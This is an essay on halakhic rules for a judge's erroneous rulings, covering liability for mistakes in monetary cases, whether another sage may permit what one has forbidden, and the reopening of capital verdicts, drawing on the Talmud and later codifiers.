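Commentators argued over how far this liability goes. In the notes on Sefaria, Falk applies it even to three experts whom both litigants had accepted. The Shakh thinks a publicly recognised expert whom the litigants accepted is exempt even on the Rosh's view. Jonathan Eybeschütz, in *Tummim*, agrees with the Shakh about the strict law, but says a judge who handed over the money himself ought to pay anyway, as a matter of conscience. An expert who only spoke does not have even that duty, since Rabbi Akiva did not suggest that Rabbi Tarfon pay for the cow.

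### Where the 100 zuz end up

In this table, an "authorised expert" has the exilarch's licence or the acceptance of both litigants, and an "unauthorised expert" has neither.

| Error | Judge | What he did, and where Simon is | Alfasi, Maimonides and Karo | The Rosh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit-law | Any expert, or accepted layman | Spoke or handed over; Simon in town | Simon returns 100 | Simon returns 100 |
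| Explicit-law | Any expert, or accepted layman | Only spoke; Simon abroad | Reuben loses 100 | Judge pays 100 (the Shakh excuses an accepted expert) |
| Explicit-law | Any expert, or accepted layman | Handed over; Simon abroad | Disputed: the judge pays 100 (Shakh) or Reuben loses it (Falk) | Judge pays 100, with the same doubt about an accepted expert |
| Weighing | Authorised expert | Spoke or handed over; Simon in town | Simon returns 100 | Simon keeps it and Reuben loses 100 |
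| Weighing | Authorised expert | Spoke or handed over; Simon abroad | Reuben loses 100 | Reuben loses 100 |
| Weighing | Unauthorised expert, or accepted layman | Only spoke; Simon in town | Simon returns 100 | Simon keeps it and the judge pays 100 |
| Weighing | Unauthorised expert, or accepted layman | Only spoke; Simon abroad | Judge pays 100 | Judge pays 100 |
| Weighing | Unauthorised expert, or accepted layman | Handed over; Simon in town or abroad | Simon keeps it and the judge pays 100 | Simon keeps it and the judge pays 100 |
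| Either | Unaccepted layman | Only spoke; Simon in town | Simon returns 100 | Simon returns 100 |
| Either | Unaccepted layman | Handed over; Simon in town | Judge pays 100 and collects it from Simon | Simon returns 100 |
| Either | Unaccepted layman | Spoke or handed over; Simon abroad | Judge pays 100 | Judge pays 100 |

The Rosh's entries for the unaccepted layman are inferred by combining the Talmudic rule that such a man's decisions are void with the Rosh's general view of indirect damage.

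The two systems differ less for Reuben than the dispute over Rav Hisda might suggest. Apart from the disputed entries, his result differs in two situations. If an authorised expert made a weighing error and Simon is still in town, Reuben gets his money back only under Maimonides and Karo. If the judge contradicted settled law and Simon has gone, Reuben gets it back only under the Rosh. If an unauthorised judge made a weighing error, Reuben gets his 100 zuz under either system, and the dispute is over whether Simon or the judge should pay him.

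### Does it matter that the judge handed over the money?

Both systems start from Sanhedrin 33a. Alfasi combines Rav Hisda's answer, that a ruling stands if the judge handed over the property, with Rav Sheshet's rule that a ruling is void if it errs in explicit law. The Rosh drops Rav Hisda's answer. Uri Sadan's *Shitat ha-Shakh be-Sugyat Dayan she-Ta'ah*, a Hebrew article on the Shakh's treatment of judges' errors, traces the disagreement to the difficulty of reconciling Sanhedrin with Bekhorot.

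In Bekhorot, even Rabbi Meir's opponents, who did not make people pay for indirect damage, would make the judge pay because he handed over the property himself. But the halakha follows Rabbi Meir, who did make people pay for indirect damage. If a judge has to pay for such damage, it seems to make no difference whether he handed over the property himself.

Hai Gaon, Sherira's son and successor, concluded that Rav Hisda's answer is not the law, because the editors needed it only to keep the Mishnah from depending on Rabbi Meir. Razah quoted this passage and agreed with it, as did Tosafot and the Rosh. Razah added that Rav Yosef, Rav Nahman and Rav Sheshet do not contradict one another, so a jurist can accept all three, and that the halakha follows Rav Nahman in money cases.

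Alfasi took Rav Hisda's answer as the conclusion because the discussion in Sanhedrin ends with it. He also denied that Rabbi Meir's rule applies to judges. He said that the rule belongs to the ordinary law of damages, and that if it covered judges, no layman would ever become one.

In *Milhamot Hashem* ("Wars of the Lord"), his defense of Alfasi against Razah, Nachmanides noted that two tractates deal differently with the judge who wrongly lets a debtor off. Bekhorot immediately gives Ravina's answer about a pledge, while in Sanhedrin the editors first reply that saying "you are exempt" counts as handing over the money.

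Rabbi Meir's opponents could not have accepted that reply, because for them a person who only speaks has done no damage. Rav Hisda must therefore have had a different reason for caring whether the judge handed over the money, and his answer does not depend on their view. Nachmanides adds that if Rav Hisda had meant what Rabbi Ile'a says in Bekhorot, the Talmud would have said so. He also argues that the halakha follows Rav Hisda because Ravina, one of the last of the amoraim, defended him.

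The contrast between the tractates is real evidence, though the editors in Sanhedrin ran into difficulty with the reply about "you are exempt", and Ravina then offered the pledge there too. That makes the two discussions look alike again, and Razah could say that they were about the same thing all along. Nachmanides can answer that the editors would not have tried the first reply at all if they had understood Rav Hisda to be talking about damages. Ravina's support for Rav Hisda is weaker evidence, since he gives the same explanation in Bekhorot, where nobody is discussing whether the ruling stands, and a later sage can explain an opinion without adopting it.

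Nachmanides also compares the judge to an informer who incites the government to seize someone's property. In his view, an informer pays only if he hands over the property himself, and a judge should not be treated more harshly than an informer. This argument concerns payment and does not show that a court should reverse the ruling.

Sadan thinks both views have problems. If Tosafot and the Rosh are right, neither Rav Hisda's answer nor Rava's argument that a judge who contradicts the Mishnah has done nothing and owes nothing is the law. These make up a large part of the page, yet there is no sign in it that they are rejected. If Alfasi is right, two almost identical discussions conflict. One requires the judge to hand over the money because it follows Rabbi Meir's opponents, and the other requires this even though it follows Rabbi Meir.

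### The Rosh's case against Alfasi

Dafyomi.co.il summarises the Rosh's other objections to Alfasi. The first concerns the Mishnah's exemption of an expert. In Bekhorot, this exemption directly follows the line about a non-expert, whose ruling stands and who must pay. The Rosh argued that the two lines must describe the same situation, so an expert's ruling also stands, but he does not have to pay. Under Maimonides' rules, by contrast, a court reverses an authorised expert's ruling.

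The Rosh found the same pattern in the rule about licences. Rav and Samuel agreed that a judge who wants to be exempt if he errs should get permission from the exilarch. The Rosh took this to mean that the judge's ruling stands, because the judge would need no exemption if Simon had to return the money.

The Rosh also argues from a passage about loans early in tractate Sanhedrin. The Talmud asks why laymen, whom the Sages allow to judge loans, should not be exempt from paying when they err. It answers that an exemption would close the door on borrowers all the more, because lenders would be afraid of losing their money. The Rosh reasons that an exemption could frighten a lender only if he had no other way to recover his money. If courts reversed mistaken rulings, a lender who had wrongly lost would collect from the borrower, and it would not matter to him whether the judge paid.

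All three arguments assume that if a court can reverse the ruling, there is no loss for the judge to cover. A defender of Alfasi can reply that there may well be one, because the borrower may have vanished or gone bankrupt before anyone noticed the mistake. So even if courts reversed every mistaken ruling, a judge could need an exemption from liability, and a lender could fear that exemption. Maimonides' text fits this reply, since he discusses the judge's liability only after saying that the ruling cannot be undone.

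The Talmud's discussion still favors the Rosh, since the objector on Sanhedrin 33a refuted Rav Yosef with the same assumption, and nobody there replies that the exemption might be for cases in which the winner has disappeared.

The Rosh's last objection, that Alfasi's rules are unfair, is hard to answer. Under those rules, a ruling can stand when nobody had accepted the judge, but a court reverses it when both litigants had accepted him. The Rosh thought the opposite would be more reasonable, because people who choose their judge have a better reason to live with his mistakes. Alfasi's only defence is that he is not rewarding the unauthorised judge, who has to pay for the loss he caused.

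### Indirect damage

A thief who took Reuben's money would owe it to him. The judge held the money only briefly, if at all, and Reuben paid because of the ruling. Whether the judge is liable depends on the law of *garmi*, damage that a person causes indirectly.

Sadan quotes Nachmanides' definition, by which Rabbi Meir imposes liability when the damage is bound to follow from what the person did and does not depend on anyone else's decision. This helps to explain when Alfasi lets Reuben sue an unaccepted layman. If the layman handed over the money, he did the damage himself and Reuben can claim from him at once. If he only gave the ruling, Reuben must first try Simon, because the loss is uncertain until Simon fails to repay. Falk's reading of Maimonides instead lets Reuben claim from the layman directly.

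Nachmanides uses the same idea to defend a judge who only pronounced his ruling. If the law requires Simon to return the money, the loss becomes certain because Simon leaves, not because of what the judge said. On this reasoning the judge would be exempt even when the money is gone. Maimonides and Karo do not go that far, and make an accepted layman pay if nobody can reverse the result of his error in weighing opinions.

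Jurists also disagreed about what kind of liability *garmi* is. Some of the Tosafists thought it was a fine, which the Sages imposed to discourage people from harming others indirectly. Nachmanides thought it was ordinary liability for damage. If it is a fine, it might not apply to someone who meant no harm. The Vilna Gaon used this point to explain the whole dispute over judges. He said Alfasi follows the view that the Sages did not fine people for accidents as if they had acted deliberately, so a judge who made an honest mistake is exempt, while Tosafot follow the view that the Sages did impose such fines.

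This elegant explanation does not fit what Alfasi wrote. He gave a different reason, that laymen would refuse to judge, and he did make a layman whom the parties had not accepted as judge pay for indirect damage. Sadan, too, concludes from this that Alfasi did not regard *garmi* as a fine.

### Why a judge might not have to pay

The usual reason for exempting judges is that nobody would take the job otherwise. Alfasi said this about laymen, and the annotator on Sefaria repeats it about judges in general. The policy is sensible, but Alfasi's argument is weaker than it seems, because Maimonides and Karo make accepted laymen pay for some weighing errors, and Jewish communities still found laymen to judge. Some of these laymen may not have known about the rule, or may have expected that the litigants would not discover a mistake.

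A second reason for leniency is that the judge, as Nachmanides describes him, ruled under a kind of compulsion. The Torah obliges him to judge, he is fit to do it, and his own mind led him into the error. The Sages were therefore lenient about what he said, though not about what he did with his hands. Nimukei Yosef similarly argues that experts are exempt because the Torah requires them to judge. This reasoning fits the expert much better than the accepted layman, who could have refused to judge.

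The Sages let laymen judge in order to protect lenders, and that reason can also weigh against exempting laymen who err. A lender who loses because of a layman's mistake is not protected if the layman owes him nothing. The Talmud resolves the question of laymen's liability in the lender's favor, so a layman who wants to be exempt must get the exemption from the litigants or, if he is learned enough, from the exilarch.

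In the Talmud, Mar Zutra, a son of Rav Nahman, made a mistake in judging a case, and Rav Yosef told him that he was exempt from paying only if the litigants had accepted him as judge. He did not need their permission to judge. A Hebrew lecture on the expert judge explains that the exilarch's licence, too, only excuses an expert from paying, since he may judge without it. It quotes Nachmanides as saying that an expert in this sense does not need the ancient ordination that was believed to go back to Moses.

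My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 5* compares the exilarch's licence to a modern judge's or doctor's liability insurance. The comparison fits the judge, since both let him work without fear of ruin, but the two are very different for Reuben. An insurer would pay him, while under the exilarch's licence he gets nothing if the money cannot be recovered. On the Rosh's view, he gets nothing even if Simon still has the coins.

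### The judge who forgot the Mishnah

Under Karo's rules, a layman accepted as a judge who overlooks a line of the Mishnah pays nothing if Simon has gone, while one who overlooks the general practice of other judges pays 100 zuz. Maimonides says the judge who forgot the Mishnah did not intend to cause a loss, but the other layman did not intend to cause one either.

Karo addressed the problem in the *Kesef Mishneh*, his commentary on Maimonides. He said that the Talmud exempts a judge from paying for indirect damage only in the story of Rabbi Tarfon, which is about an error in explicit law. In Karo's account, Maimonides therefore limited the exemption to such errors and otherwise made the judge pay so that the litigant would not lose. Sadan objects that Karo explains where the rule came from but gives no reason for it.

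*Lehem Mishneh*, a sixteenth-century commentary on Maimonides by Abraham de Boton, tries to supply a reason for the difference. It argues that a judge does not expect to contradict the Mishnah, so if he does, he has caused the loss unintentionally. But he knows that he may misjudge an open dispute, so if he rules anyway, he has in a sense accepted the risk. This would be a good argument if the judge's error were always a poor choice between two opinions. But Maimonides defines a weighing error as not knowing the general practice, and it is hard to see why a judge should foresee that gap in his knowledge any more than a gap in his knowledge of the Mishnah.

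Razah blamed the litigant. He held that a mistake about the Mishnah is so plain that Reuben could have found it by asking around, and should have done so before paying. Solomon ibn Adret, a leading rabbi of thirteenth-century Barcelona, said much the same. Sadan points out that few litigants could do this, and it is an odd thing to ask of a man who went to a judge because he did not know the law. Rabad thought that a mistake so unlikely must be divine punishment for the litigant, but this does not explain the judge's part in it.

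The Shakh's explanation is the most useful. He thought the two judges were equally to blame, or equally innocent, but that their rulings differed in legal force. When a judge contradicts settled law, his ruling is void from the start, and Reuben keeps his right to the money. When a judge errs in weighing opinions, his ruling has some force because the opinion he followed is a possible one. The ruling stands until he undoes it, so he is responsible for undoing it and pays if he fails.

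The Shakh supported this with Maimonides' Hebrew. Maimonides writes that the ruling "goes back" after an explicit-law error, but that it "shall go back" after an accepted layman's weighing error. The Shakh took the first phrase to mean that the reversal happens by itself, and the second as an instruction to the judge. That is a lot to infer from a change of verb, especially as Maimonides uses the first phrase again for the weighing error of an authorised expert. The distinction may still be right, and it answers the question that Rav Assi's verb left open, whether the judge has to act before the loser can recover his money.

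### When the judge takes the coins himself

Karo's text does not mention the case in which the judge who forgot the Mishnah took the 100 zuz from Reuben and gave them to Simon, who then left. Sadan reports that, according to the *Kesef Mishneh*, the judge must pay, as someone who has done damage with his own hands. Falk and Joel Sirkis, the seventeenth-century Polish commentator known as the Bach, exempt him because he did not intend to cause a loss. Sirkis added that a judge who ignores the basic law is not acting as a judge at all, so his ruling has no effect. Sadan asks why this view excuses a judge who took money from a man who did not owe it.

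The Shakh gave his own reason for making the judge pay. When the judge takes the coins, he steps into Simon's place and becomes like someone who has borrowed from Reuben. Reuben can then claim the money only from the judge, not from Simon. The judge can claim it from Simon, but if Simon has spent the money or sailed away with it, the judge bears the loss.

Sadan explains that Reuben gives the money to the judge because he trusts him, and would not have paid Simon of his own accord. Sadan sees the payment as more like a gift to the judge, made in the mistaken belief that the law required it, than as damage the judge does to Reuben. This is ingenious, but someone who gives money to a court officer to pass on usually thinks he is paying his opponent.

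The Shakh combines rules from both camps. He sides with the Rosh on errors in weighing opinions, so the ruling stands and an unprotected judge pays whether or not he handed over the money. After an error in explicit law, he makes the judge pay only if he handed over the money. He applies the same rule to an unaccepted layman, who owes nothing if he only gave his opinion. The Shakh reasons that a man whose ruling is void is like a passer-by in the market who gives bad advice and cannot be sued for it.

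Razah would have exempted the unaccepted layman in both cases, reasoning that Reuben was foolish to listen to him, unless the layman forced Reuben to pay, which would make him a robber. Alfasi would have made the layman pay in both cases. Sadan argues that the Shakh had a consistent theory, though he seems to pick results one at a time. The Shakh does not say so, but in these cases he reaches other jurists' results by his own reasoning, which supports Sadan's argument.

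The remedy is more complicated when the judge's explicit-law error was to order a payment on a question that the Talmud left unresolved (*teiku*). If the claimant has already seized the property with the judge's permission, he may be allowed to keep it, because jurists disagree about whether seizure counts when the law is in doubt. Eybeschütz thought it did, and that the person who lost the property could demand payment from the judge. Jacob Lorberbaum, writing a generation or two later in *Netivot ha-Mishpat*, exempted the judge on every view.

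### Judges whom the community compels to serve

The arguments about willingness to judge assume that the judge could have refused, but by the thirteenth century some communities were forcing people to serve. Mordechai ben Hillel, a German rabbi who died in 1298, reports that his teacher Meir of Rothenburg held that judges were still liable in his day. Meir added that even if someone argued that judges are now exempt because they are forced to judge, they must still withdraw a mistaken ruling, and if they refuse, it is proper for them to pay.

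The Rema turned the argument into a rule. In his gloss, he exempts judges from paying if the litigants agreed to accept the ruling "whether law or error". He also exempts the judges of his own day, because the community forced them to serve against their will. Judges must still take back a mistaken ruling, and must pay if they refuse.

The Shakh objected that the evidence did not support the Rema's unqualified statement, and thought he should have written "some say". Meir had not been certain, and had said only "even if you will say". The Rosh and his son the Tur, who lived in the same period or a little later, wrote that judges are liable and made no exception for those whom the community compelled. The Shakh seems right about Meir's words, but his objection does not show that the exemption is mistaken, since neither the Rosh nor the Tur had considered and rejected it.

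The Vilna Gaon found support for the Rema in the Talmud's question about laymen, which assumes that a person with the right to judge should not have to pay when he errs. He also compared these judges to an expert, who is exempt because he could have done nothing else. But the Talmud answered its question by making laymen liable so that people would keep lending, and a lender is just as exposed when the judge was serving under compulsion. Perhaps the Rema's condition is the best answer to this, since a judge who must withdraw his mistake or pay for it gives the lender some protection, at least while the borrower still has the money.

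The condition is harder to apply under the Rosh's rules. The same gloss first reports the view that a ruling stands after a weighing error even if the judge only announced it. If Simon is entitled to keep the money, the judge has nothing to withdraw. The duty makes better sense after an explicit-law error, or under Karo's rules, where the judge can still undo a weighing error if he did not hand over the money.

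The other exemption in the gloss depends on the litigants' exact words. If they accept a layman to judge them according to law, he pays for an error in weighing opinions. If they accept him "whether law or error", he does not, so a layman can protect himself by asking for that wording before he hears the case.

### Settlements to avoid an oath

A judge's mistake can also cost Reuben money even if the court never orders him to pay. When a claimant has too little proof, the court may require the defendant to swear that he owes nothing. Because an oath is a grave matter, a defendant may prefer to give up some money even when he could swear truthfully.

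Suppose Simon claims 100 zuz from Reuben, and the judge wrongly tells Reuben to take an oath. Reuben offers Simon 40 zuz to drop the demand, and they seal the bargain with a *kinyan*, a formal act that makes an agreement binding. Reuben later learns that the law did not require the oath. Maimonides rules that the settlement is void, and Karo closes the chapter with the same rule. Reuben agreed to pay only to escape the oath, and a *kinyan* made by mistake has no force.

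The rule also applies if Simon was the one who had to swear and gave up part of what Reuben owed him. It does not depend on whether the judge was an expert or handed anything over, because it comes from the law of agreements. Reuben made his bargain on a false assumption, and it makes no difference that the assumption came from a judge. If Reuben had settled because he was tired of the dispute or thought Simon might be right, the mistake about the oath would not obviously help him.

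Maimonides does not say whether the kind of error matters here. Under his rules it would rarely matter, since courts reverse most mistaken rulings of either kind. It might matter on the Rosh's view. If the judge imposed the oath by following the less common side of an open dispute, his ruling stands, so Reuben did have to swear and got what he paid for. Simon could then argue that the bargain involved no mistake, and keep the 40 zuz.

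## Ritual rulings and criminal verdicts

Jewish jurists also used the distinction between explicit-law errors and weighing errors in ritual questions and capital trials, although these are not disputes between two people over the same money, as Simon and Reuben's case was. In ritual questions the distinction works alongside a strong preference for leaving a prohibition in place, and in capital cases alongside a preference for acquittal.

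### Yalta's second opinion

Jewish law forbids a couple to have sexual relations while the wife is menstrually impure, and only some kinds of blood make her so. In Talmudic times a woman who was unsure could show a sample to a sage, who judged it mainly by colour. These judgments were very difficult, and Rabbi Yohanan stopped making them because Rabbi Hanina kept reaching the opposite answer.

*Niddah 20*, a translation of the leaf that covers these examinations, has the story that later jurists relied on. Yalta, the wife of Rav Nahman, showed a sample to Rabba bar bar Hana, who told her it was impure. She then took it to Rav Yitzhak, the son of Rav Yehuda, who told her it was pure. The editors object that Rav Yitzhak had no right to do this. They quote a baraita, a teaching of the tannaim from outside the Mishnah, which says that a sage may not declare pure what another has declared impure,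 or permit what another has forbidden.

The editors answer that Rav Yitzhak at first told Yalta the blood was impure. He declared it pure only after she explained that Rabba bar bar Hana always ruled blood of this colour pure, but had a pain in his eye that day. The editors then ask whether Rav Yitzhak could believe her about the earlier rulings. They conclude that the story doesn't settle this, because he may have relied on his own learning.

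If Yalta was right, Rabba bar bar Hana had not seen the blood properly, so his colleague could set the ruling aside without disagreeing with him about the law. This mistake fits neither kind of error, because he had not forgotten a text or chosen the less-followed side of a dispute.

Under a companion teaching in Avodah Zarah 7a (translated on Sefaria), someone who asks a sage and is told that a thing is impure or forbidden may not ask another sage and have him rule it pure or permitted. If two sages are sitting together and disagree, the questioner follows the one who is greater in wisdom and number, or the stricter if neither is greater. Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korha held instead that one follows the stricter sage on a Torah law and the more lenient on a rabbinic one, and Rav Yosef said that the halakha agrees with him. In the Tosefta's version, the questioner looks for a third sage before following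 the stricter answer.

Someone who hears both opinions at once may be able to act on the lenient one, but someone who first hears the strict opinion alone must follow it. The difference must come from something other than which sage was right.

### Three reasons for the rule

Rashi explains the rule by saying that a colleague who contradicts the first sage dishonours him. Nissim of Gerona adds that contradictory rulings make it look as though there were two Torahs. Rabad instead holds that once a sage forbids something, the prohibition attaches to the thing itself and nobody can remove it.

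Writers describe Rabad's reason in two ways. *Gray Matter III, Halachic Process, Appealing a Halachic Decision*, an essay on reversing rabbinic decisions, compares it to a vow. Anyone who brings a question to a rabbi submits to his jurisdiction, and so prohibits the thing to himself if the answer is strict. But in the Hebrew passages of Nissim of Gerona and Solomon ibn Adret that Sefaria prints, the first sage's ruling makes the thing forbidden. The difference could matter to other people. If the owner of a chicken has bound only herself, a neighbour who never asked might still be able to eat it, but if the ruling has changed the chicken's status, he cannot.

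The reasons lead to different results. *Don't Tread On Me* (Jewish Press, 2025), a newspaper column about the rule, works out several of these results for Rashi and for the Ritva (Yom Tov ibn Asevilli, a medieval Spanish commentator), and credits the attached prohibition to the Ritva. The entries for two Torahs are inferences from the reason itself.

| Situation | The first sage's dignity | The appearance of two Torahs | An attached prohibition |
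| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first sage permitted the chicken. May a second forbid it? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A similar chicken turns up a month later. May another sage permit it? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A second sage broke the rule and permitted the first chicken. Is it permitted? | Yes, at least if he was the greater scholar or disproved the first ruling | Unclear | No |
| The first sage changes his mind. May he permit it? | Yes | Yes, since the two rulings no longer conflict | No |

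Abraham, in *A Sage Who Forbade*, thinks the rule obviously covers only the specific case, so he would let another sage permit the second chicken. He suggests the sages probably adopted the rule as a policy to keep ignorant people from treating Jewish law with contempt. This is close to the worry about two Torahs, though he is more concerned with people who shop for answers than with how the law looks.

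The wording of the teachings favours Rabad. They mention only a sage who forbids and a colleague who then permits, whereas a rule about dignity should also protect a lenient sage. Ibn Adret, who preferred Rabad's explanation, also argued from the phrase "his colleague may not permit", which he took to mean that any permission the second sage gives has no effect.

The Jerusalem Talmud has a story that seems to point the other way. Rabbi Simon permitted something, Rabbi Ami forbade it, and Rabbi Simon was angry. What follows looks like a teaching that a person who has received a lenient answer should not ask again, in case the second sage forbids. In their gloss on Avodah Zarah 7a, Tosafot read this line as a question asking why he was angry, when nobody ever taught such a thing. They point out that Rabbi Yudan concludes the passage by reversing the events, so that Rabbi Ami forbade first and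 was angry when Rabbi Simon permitted. That ending makes their reading plausible, although the reading turns a statement into its opposite.

Another story on the same leaf as Yalta's could count against Rabad. Rabbi Judah the Patriarch examined some blood at night and declared it impure, declared it pure in the morning, and later declared it impure again. If his first ruling had attached a prohibition that even he could not remove, he could not have declared the blood pure in the morning. Rabad could answer that the Patriarch thought he had seen it badly in the dark. A ruling made when the rabbi could not see well might attach no prohibition, and the same answer would cover the case of Rabba bar bar Hana's sore eye.

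Tosafot give two explanations for why Yalta could ask a second sage. In Niddah they say that the prohibition applies to the second sage, not the questioner. She may ask as often as she likes, and her asking may lead the second sage to look harder and find that the first was wrong. In Avodah Zarah they say that she may ask again only if she tells the second sage about the first ruling, as Yalta did.

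### The Rema's rule for ritual questions

Even on Rabad's view, a prohibition takes hold only if the first sage made a real ruling. Ibn Adret limits the discussion to questions that depend on weighing opinions, and says that if a sage erred in explicit law, what he forbade can still be permitted. Rava reasoned in the same way about Rabbi Tarfon's cow, which was also a ritual case. A sage may not permit what a colleague has forbidden, but nobody on Sanhedrin 33a asks how the Sages at Yavneh could permit the cow. One answer is that Rabbi Tarfon had erred in a matter of Mishnah, as the editors held. Another possible answer is that the Sages outranked him.

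Errors in weighing opinions caused more disagreement. In the Avodah Zarah gloss, Tosafot allow the second sage to permit the thing if he can persuade the first to retract his ruling, whether the first erred in a matter of Mishnah "or even in weighing opinions". The Hebrew notes in Sefaria place Tosafot with Rabad, on the grounds that if dignity were the concern, nothing could be more insulting than telling a second rabbi that the first had forbidden it. This is a reasonable point about the questioner, but if a prohibition had already attached to the thing, the first sage could not remove it by changing his mind after a weighing error. Tosafot's rule that he can still retract therefore fits Rashi's reason better.

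The Rema takes a middle course in his gloss on Yoreh De'ah 242:31, in the part of the Shulchan Arukh that covers food, purity and other ritual matters. According to *Gray Matter III*, he follows Nissim of Gerona. A second rabbi may overrule the first if the first made an error in explicit law. If the second rabbi thinks the first made an error in weighing opinions, he should try to persuade him to retract, but the ruling stands if the first refuses.

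Suppose Miriam finds an odd mark on her chicken's lung and shows it to Rabbi Levi, who forbids the chicken. She then takes it to Rabbi Adler and tells him what happened. If the Mishnah plainly permits birds with this mark and Rabbi Levi had forgotten it, Rabbi Adler can permit the chicken at once. If two authorities disagree about the mark, and Rabbi Levi followed the strict one while nearly all other rabbis follow the lenient one, Rabbi Adler has to talk to Rabbi Levi. If Rabbi Levi stands by his ruling, Miriam cannot eat the chicken.

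*Hokhmat Adam*, an early nineteenth-century code by Abraham Danzig, goes further. If the second rabbi cannot support his view with proofs, the strict ruling stands even if the first rabbi retracts it. This guards against Rabbi Levi giving way out of politeness to a colleague, or because Miriam is upset. It also makes the outcome depend less on a rabbi's account of his own thinking, which was the problem with the Rosh's rule about a judge who had not seen a Gaon's letter.

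Nobody else has a claim on the chicken, so if Rabbi Levi changes his mind, his retraction takes nothing from anyone. Perhaps that is why the Rema could allow a rabbi to be persuaded to retract here, although the Rosh let rulings in monetary cases stand despite errors in weighing opinions.

### A more eminent rabbi

Rav Nahman required a court greater in wisdom and number to reverse a money ruling. Jurists asked whether a more eminent rabbi could likewise permit what a lesser one had forbidden. Rabad held that he could not, since rank has no effect on a prohibition that already exists. Nissim of Gerona thought that he could, explaining the rule against permitting what another rabbi has forbidden as a matter of honour.

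The Shakh records both opinions among medieval authorities on whether a greater rabbi may overturn a lesser one's ruling for an error in weighing opinions. Yechiel Michel Epstein, in the *Arukh HaShulchan*, a code from the late nineteenth century, leaned towards allowing it because people should presume that the more eminent rabbi's reasoning is better. *Hokhmat Adam* also treats this as the main view. Ovadia Yosef, a twentieth-century Sephardic chief rabbi of Israel, ruled that even a great rabbi may overturn a lesser one's ruling only for an error in explicit law.

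Epstein's argument would be stronger if people could agree on which rabbi is greater. *Gray Matter III* notes that this is often very difficult to decide, and a questioner who wants a lenient answer has a reason to think highly of the rabbi who gives it. An older gloss on the Rosh, cited by Sefaria, takes greatness "in number" to mean having taught or convinced more students. Students are easier to count, but their number reflects a rabbi's influence more than his learning.

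Rank also matters before anyone has ruled. In his gloss on Choshen Mishpat 25:2, the Rema tells people to be strict about a Torah prohibition and lenient about a rabbinic one when equal authorities disagree. They may not rely on a lesser authority against a greater one, even in an emergency, unless there would also be a serious loss. The Shakh was stricter. Maimonides had repeated Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korha's rule without mentioning rank, so in Torah law the Shakh would not rely on a greater authority's leniency when a lesser one was strict. In rabbinic matters, he would not rely on a lesser authority's leniency against a greater one.

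Under the same gloss, if a town has been lenient because one sage permitted something, and another sage comes and forbids it, the townspeople must follow the prohibition. This fits Rabad's asymmetry, though it concerns a continuing custom rather than a ruling on a single chicken.

Two other facts can undo a strict ruling without any dispute about its merits. Epstein holds that a ruling by a scholar who is not qualified to decide law is void, and that a community's own rabbi may reverse a decision that someone else issued in his territory. Ovadia Yosef extended the idea of territory to a whole tradition by treating Karo as, in effect, the local rabbi of all Sephardic Jews. If a rabbi gives a Sephardic Jew an answer that follows Ashkenazic authorities against Karo, another rabbi may therefore overturn it. This comes close to Yair Bacharach's view that explicit law varies by place, but Yosef's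 argument rests on jurisdiction, so he doesn't have to say that the first rabbi was ignorant of anything.

### Buying on a rabbi's word

A mistaken ritual ruling can also cost someone money. Suppose David asks a rabbi whether the meat on a stall is kosher. The rabbi says yes, David buys it, and the rabbi later turns out to be wrong.

According to the notes in Sefaria, the Shakh decided the case by the kind of error. If the rabbi contradicted settled law, the purchase is void and David may return the meat. If the rabbi made a weighing error, David must keep the meat, and the rabbi must compensate him unless the rabbi is a recognised authority. Jonathan Eybeschütz disagreed in *Tummim*, holding that the purchase is void, so the seller must return the money and take back the meat.

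The Shakh was applying his general theory that a ruling based on a weighing error has some legal force until the judge undoes it. David relied on such a ruling when he bought the meat, so he made no mistake that would cancel the sale. But the seller had not asked for a ruling and may not have known about the question. It is odd that his right to keep the money depends on whether a rabbi he never met overlooked a line of the Mishnah rather than a common practice.

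Eybeschütz's result looks more like the ordinary law of sales, in which a buyer who was mistaken about something basic can cancel the sale. It also resembles Maimonides' rule that a settlement is void if a man made it to escape an oath he did not owe. If the seller had said nothing about the meat being kosher, he might object that it was exactly what he had said it was. The strength of Eybeschütz's position would then depend on whether both sides understood that David wanted kosher meat.

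A rabbi's liability for a mistaken ritual ruling depends partly on what qualifies him as an expert. Nimukei Yosef held that a judge in money cases needed authorisation from a court in the Land of Israel or from the exilarch to be free of liability, but that in ritual law it was enough to know the law and be able to reason from it. The Rema accordingly gave a qualified but unordained ritual authority the standing of an expert. Joshua Falk complained that the Rema had put this gloss in the paragraph on errors in explicit law, when the exemption concerned errors in weighing opinions. The Shakh thought the same standard should apply in both fields.

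### Reopening a capital verdict

A conviction in a capital case can always be reopened. Sanhedrin 33b derives this from Exodus 23:7, "the guiltless and the righteous slay thou not". If someone says he has an argument in a condemned man's favour as the man is leaving the court, the judges bring the man back, because he may still be guiltless. If the court has acquitted him and someone offers an argument against him, the judges may not bring him back, because he is now "righteous". The notes in the Soncino *Babylonian Talmud* explain that this means righteous in the court's judgment, though he may not be innocent.

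A conviction can be reopened whatever the kind of error. The person who speaks up may offer a new fact, a forgotten text or only a better inference. This rule is wider than the rule for monetary cases, which covers only mistakes of law. The amoraim extended it to people sentenced to flogging and to those sentenced to exile for killing someone by accident, but reversed it for a person who incites others to idolatry. Rav Shimi bar Ashi based this exception on the command in Deuteronomy 13 not to spare him, and Rav Kahana based it on the words "thou shalt surely kill him".

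Rabbi Hiyya bar Abba reported in Rabbi Yohanan's name that an acquittal can be reopened only if the judge erred in something that even the Sadducees accept. The Sadducees were a party in the time of the Second Temple who, in the rabbis' account, followed the written Torah and rejected the oral tradition. In the Soncino translation, the response to such an error is "let him go back to school and learn it", and the court reverses the acquittal.

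Rabbi Hiyya bar Abba then asked about a mistake in an adultery case. Rabbi Yohanan replied with a proverb, "While thy fire is burning, go, cut thy pumpkin and roast it", meaning that he should have read on and found the answer himself. Rabbi Hananel, an eleventh-century North African commentator, supposed that the judge had acquitted the woman because Leviticus 18:20 addresses only the man. Leviticus 20:10, two chapters later, condemns both. Any reader of the Bible could have shown the judge his mistake, so his acquittal does not stand.

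The editors wondered which acquittals the ordinary rule still protected. Rabbi Abbahu gave the example of a judge who erred about "unnatural intercourse", which the rabbis prohibited based on their interpretation of a phrase in Leviticus 18:22. The Sadducees did not accept that interpretation, so the acquittal stands, even though the rabbis considered the law settled and would all have said the judge was wrong.

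### The high court's mistakes in Horayot

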